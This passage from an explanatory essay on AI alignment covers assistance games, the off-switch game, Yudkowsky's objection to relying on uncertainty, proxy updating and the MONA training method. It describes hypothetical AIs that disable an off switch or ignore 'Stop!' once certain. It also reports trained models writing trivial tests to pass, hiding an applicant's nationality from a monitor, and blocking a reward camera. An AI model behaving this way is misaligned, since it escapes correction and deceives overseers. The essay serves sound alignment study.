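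The robot may still drive through the lava even if it is uncertain what lava is worth. Suppose it gives equal probability to lava being worth 0, −100 or +100 points. The route through the lava takes four steps, the route around it takes eight, and the robot loses a point for each step. The average score is −4 for going through and −8 for going around, so a robot that maximises its average score will go through. The worst possible scores are −104 and −8, so a robot that compares those will go around. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore combine the inference with risk-averse planning. Such planning would also make the robot avoid a field of gold if Alice had never mentioned gold.

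They tested the method in small grid worlds, where the robot had either a lava detector or only raw sensor readings. They report that the method did substantially better than taking the objective literally. Larger problems are harder, because an exact calculation would require working out what the robot would do under every objective Alice might have written. They use approximations and assume that the true objective is a weighted sum of features.

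The same reasoning might help with compression progress. If Schmidhuber had laboratories and concert halls in mind, "save as many bits as possible" and "learn things worth knowing" would have led to similar behaviour there. A cautious agent considering both objectives would avoid the encryption device, because it is good under the first but worthless under the second. But this works only if the agent's list of possible objectives includes something close to "learn things worth knowing", and nobody has a formula for "worth knowing".

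### Assistance games and the off switch

In 2016, Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues had already proposed a more general framework, now called an *assistance game*. In it, a person and a robot both try to maximise the person's true value V, but only the person knows V. The robot learns about V from what the person does, so the person has a reason to act in ways that teach the robot.

"The Off-Switch Game", a 2017 paper, used a small game to study whether a robot would let somebody switch it off. Suppose a robot thinks a plan has an 80 per cent chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 20 per cent chance of being worth −20. Going ahead is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average. If the robot waits and the owner stops only bad plans, the average is 0.8 × 10 = 8. The robot therefore does better by leaving the off switch alone.

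But the robot leaves the switch alone only because it is uncertain about the plan's value. If it becomes sure that the plan is worth 10, it gains nothing by waiting. If the owner also rejects good plans by mistake one time in ten, waiting lowers the average value from 10 to 9, and the robot has a reason to disable the switch. The off-switch result is calculated for a very simple game, so it doesn't show how a trained system would behave.

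### When the system becomes certain

Yudkowsky objects to relying on uncertainty because people have to write the rule by which the AI learns their values, and that rule can also be wrong. Optimisation will then find the errors in the rule.

Suppose the programmers define human values as whatever human brains want, according to some formula. While the AI knows little about brains, it treats what people say as useful evidence, so a warning not to kill the cat changes its behaviour. Later it scans a brain in detail and learns for certain that giving people heroin best satisfies the formula. When people shout "Stop!", it learns nothing new about the formula, so it carries on. The AI was safe at first because it was uncertain about the same things the programmers had got wrong, and it lost that protection when it learned more.

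If the programmers made the AI's uncertainty permanent, so that no evidence could reduce it, people's protests couldn't affect the AI's beliefs either. An AI cautious enough to never overlook a real danger may never do anything. Yudkowsky expects programmers to respond by making exceptions for cases that seem safe, and the AI would then search for mistakes in the exceptions.

The strongest reply is that people can correct the rule as well as the AI's estimates. Marklund and colleagues recommend updating the objective continually while the system operates. The designer can give feedback on what the agent does, and the agent can ask about outcomes it is unsure of or learn what the designer wants from its surroundings. Their theorem about information assumes the designer fixes the proxy in advance, so it doesn't apply to such a system. They haven't shown that updating avoids catastrophe, and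 they leave that question to future research.

This reply works only if the system lets people make the correction after it has become certain, so people need a means of control that doesn't depend on its uncertainty. Limiting optimisation might help. If an AI has the wrong rule but can make an action at most 100 times as likely as a person would, people have more chance of noticing a problem before the AI does something disastrous. Yudkowsky accepts that mild optimisation could reduce the damage if it works most of the time, but warns that any loophole in the definition of "mild" would be another error for the AI to exploit.

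Changing the proxy can lead to the best possible outcome if the designer has enough information. Neth describes a method from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell that compares how much each feature adds to V per unit of resources. At any moment, the proxy contains only the features with the highest and lowest ratios, and the other features stay constant. In the earlier website example, revenue and engagement start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each. Optimising revenue and diversity together brings both to 5. Optimising engagement and well-being together also brings both to 5, and V reaches its maximum of 20.

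Neth objects that the designer would need to measure every feature and know how much each affects V, and someone who could do that would hardly need a proxy. But he thinks changing proxies over time can sometimes avoid failure. Using several proxies at once may also help, but they could all miss the same feature.

### Judging actions instead of outcomes

The arguments about bad maxima mostly concern objectives that score outcomes. A designer could instead score the actions themselves, for example by training a system to imitate people. Marklund and colleagues point out that imitation only teaches what people already know how to do, whereas a designer can reward an agent for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it.

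Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a compromise between the two. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent gets credit for the rewards that follow from an action, however late they arrive. It can therefore learn a long plan that nobody understands. Under MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, training considers only

reward for the present step + an overseer's approval of that step.

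The overseer, a person or another model, judges how useful the step seems for the future. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer. The overseer must not base approval on how the plan turned out, because successful tricks would then earn approval and the original problem would return.

In one of the three tasks used to test MONA, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as ones that all had the same answer, and then an easy program to pass them. MONA removed this incentive by giving the choice of tests no credit for later success. Across ten training runs, the model trained with MONA scored lower on the measured reward but did much better on separate, high-quality tests.

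In another task, a model rewrote loan applications and then decided whether to accept them. Ordinary training taught it to hide the applicant's nationality in the rewritten text, where a monitor wouldn't notice it, and then use it in the decision. In the third task, an agent in a grid world was supposed to score with one block, but it could obstruct the camera that its reward depended on and then score twice. MONA prevented both tricks. The first two tasks used the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash but had only two steps each, and the grid-world task was longer but a toy problem. All three are small tests compared with the work that current AI agents do.

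Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent trained with MONA has no incentive to influence later situations or rewards for their own sake. It still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the current step. MONA can't prevent reward hacking that takes only one step, such as telling users what they want to hear, and it doesn't stop a system from pursuing bad plans for reasons that don't come from MONA training.

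An agent trained with MONA won't learn good plans that the overseer can't recognise. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts at first took for a blunder and later considered brilliant. An overseer would probably have rejected it. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA for the systems of the time, because they thought the risks were still limited, and proposed it for future systems with strongly superhuman abilities.

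The protection it gives depends on what counts as a step. If an agent has to choose and connect the parts of an encryption device one at a time, the overseer has many chances to ask what the device is for. If the agent can write and run a program in one step, the overseer has to understand the whole program before approving it.
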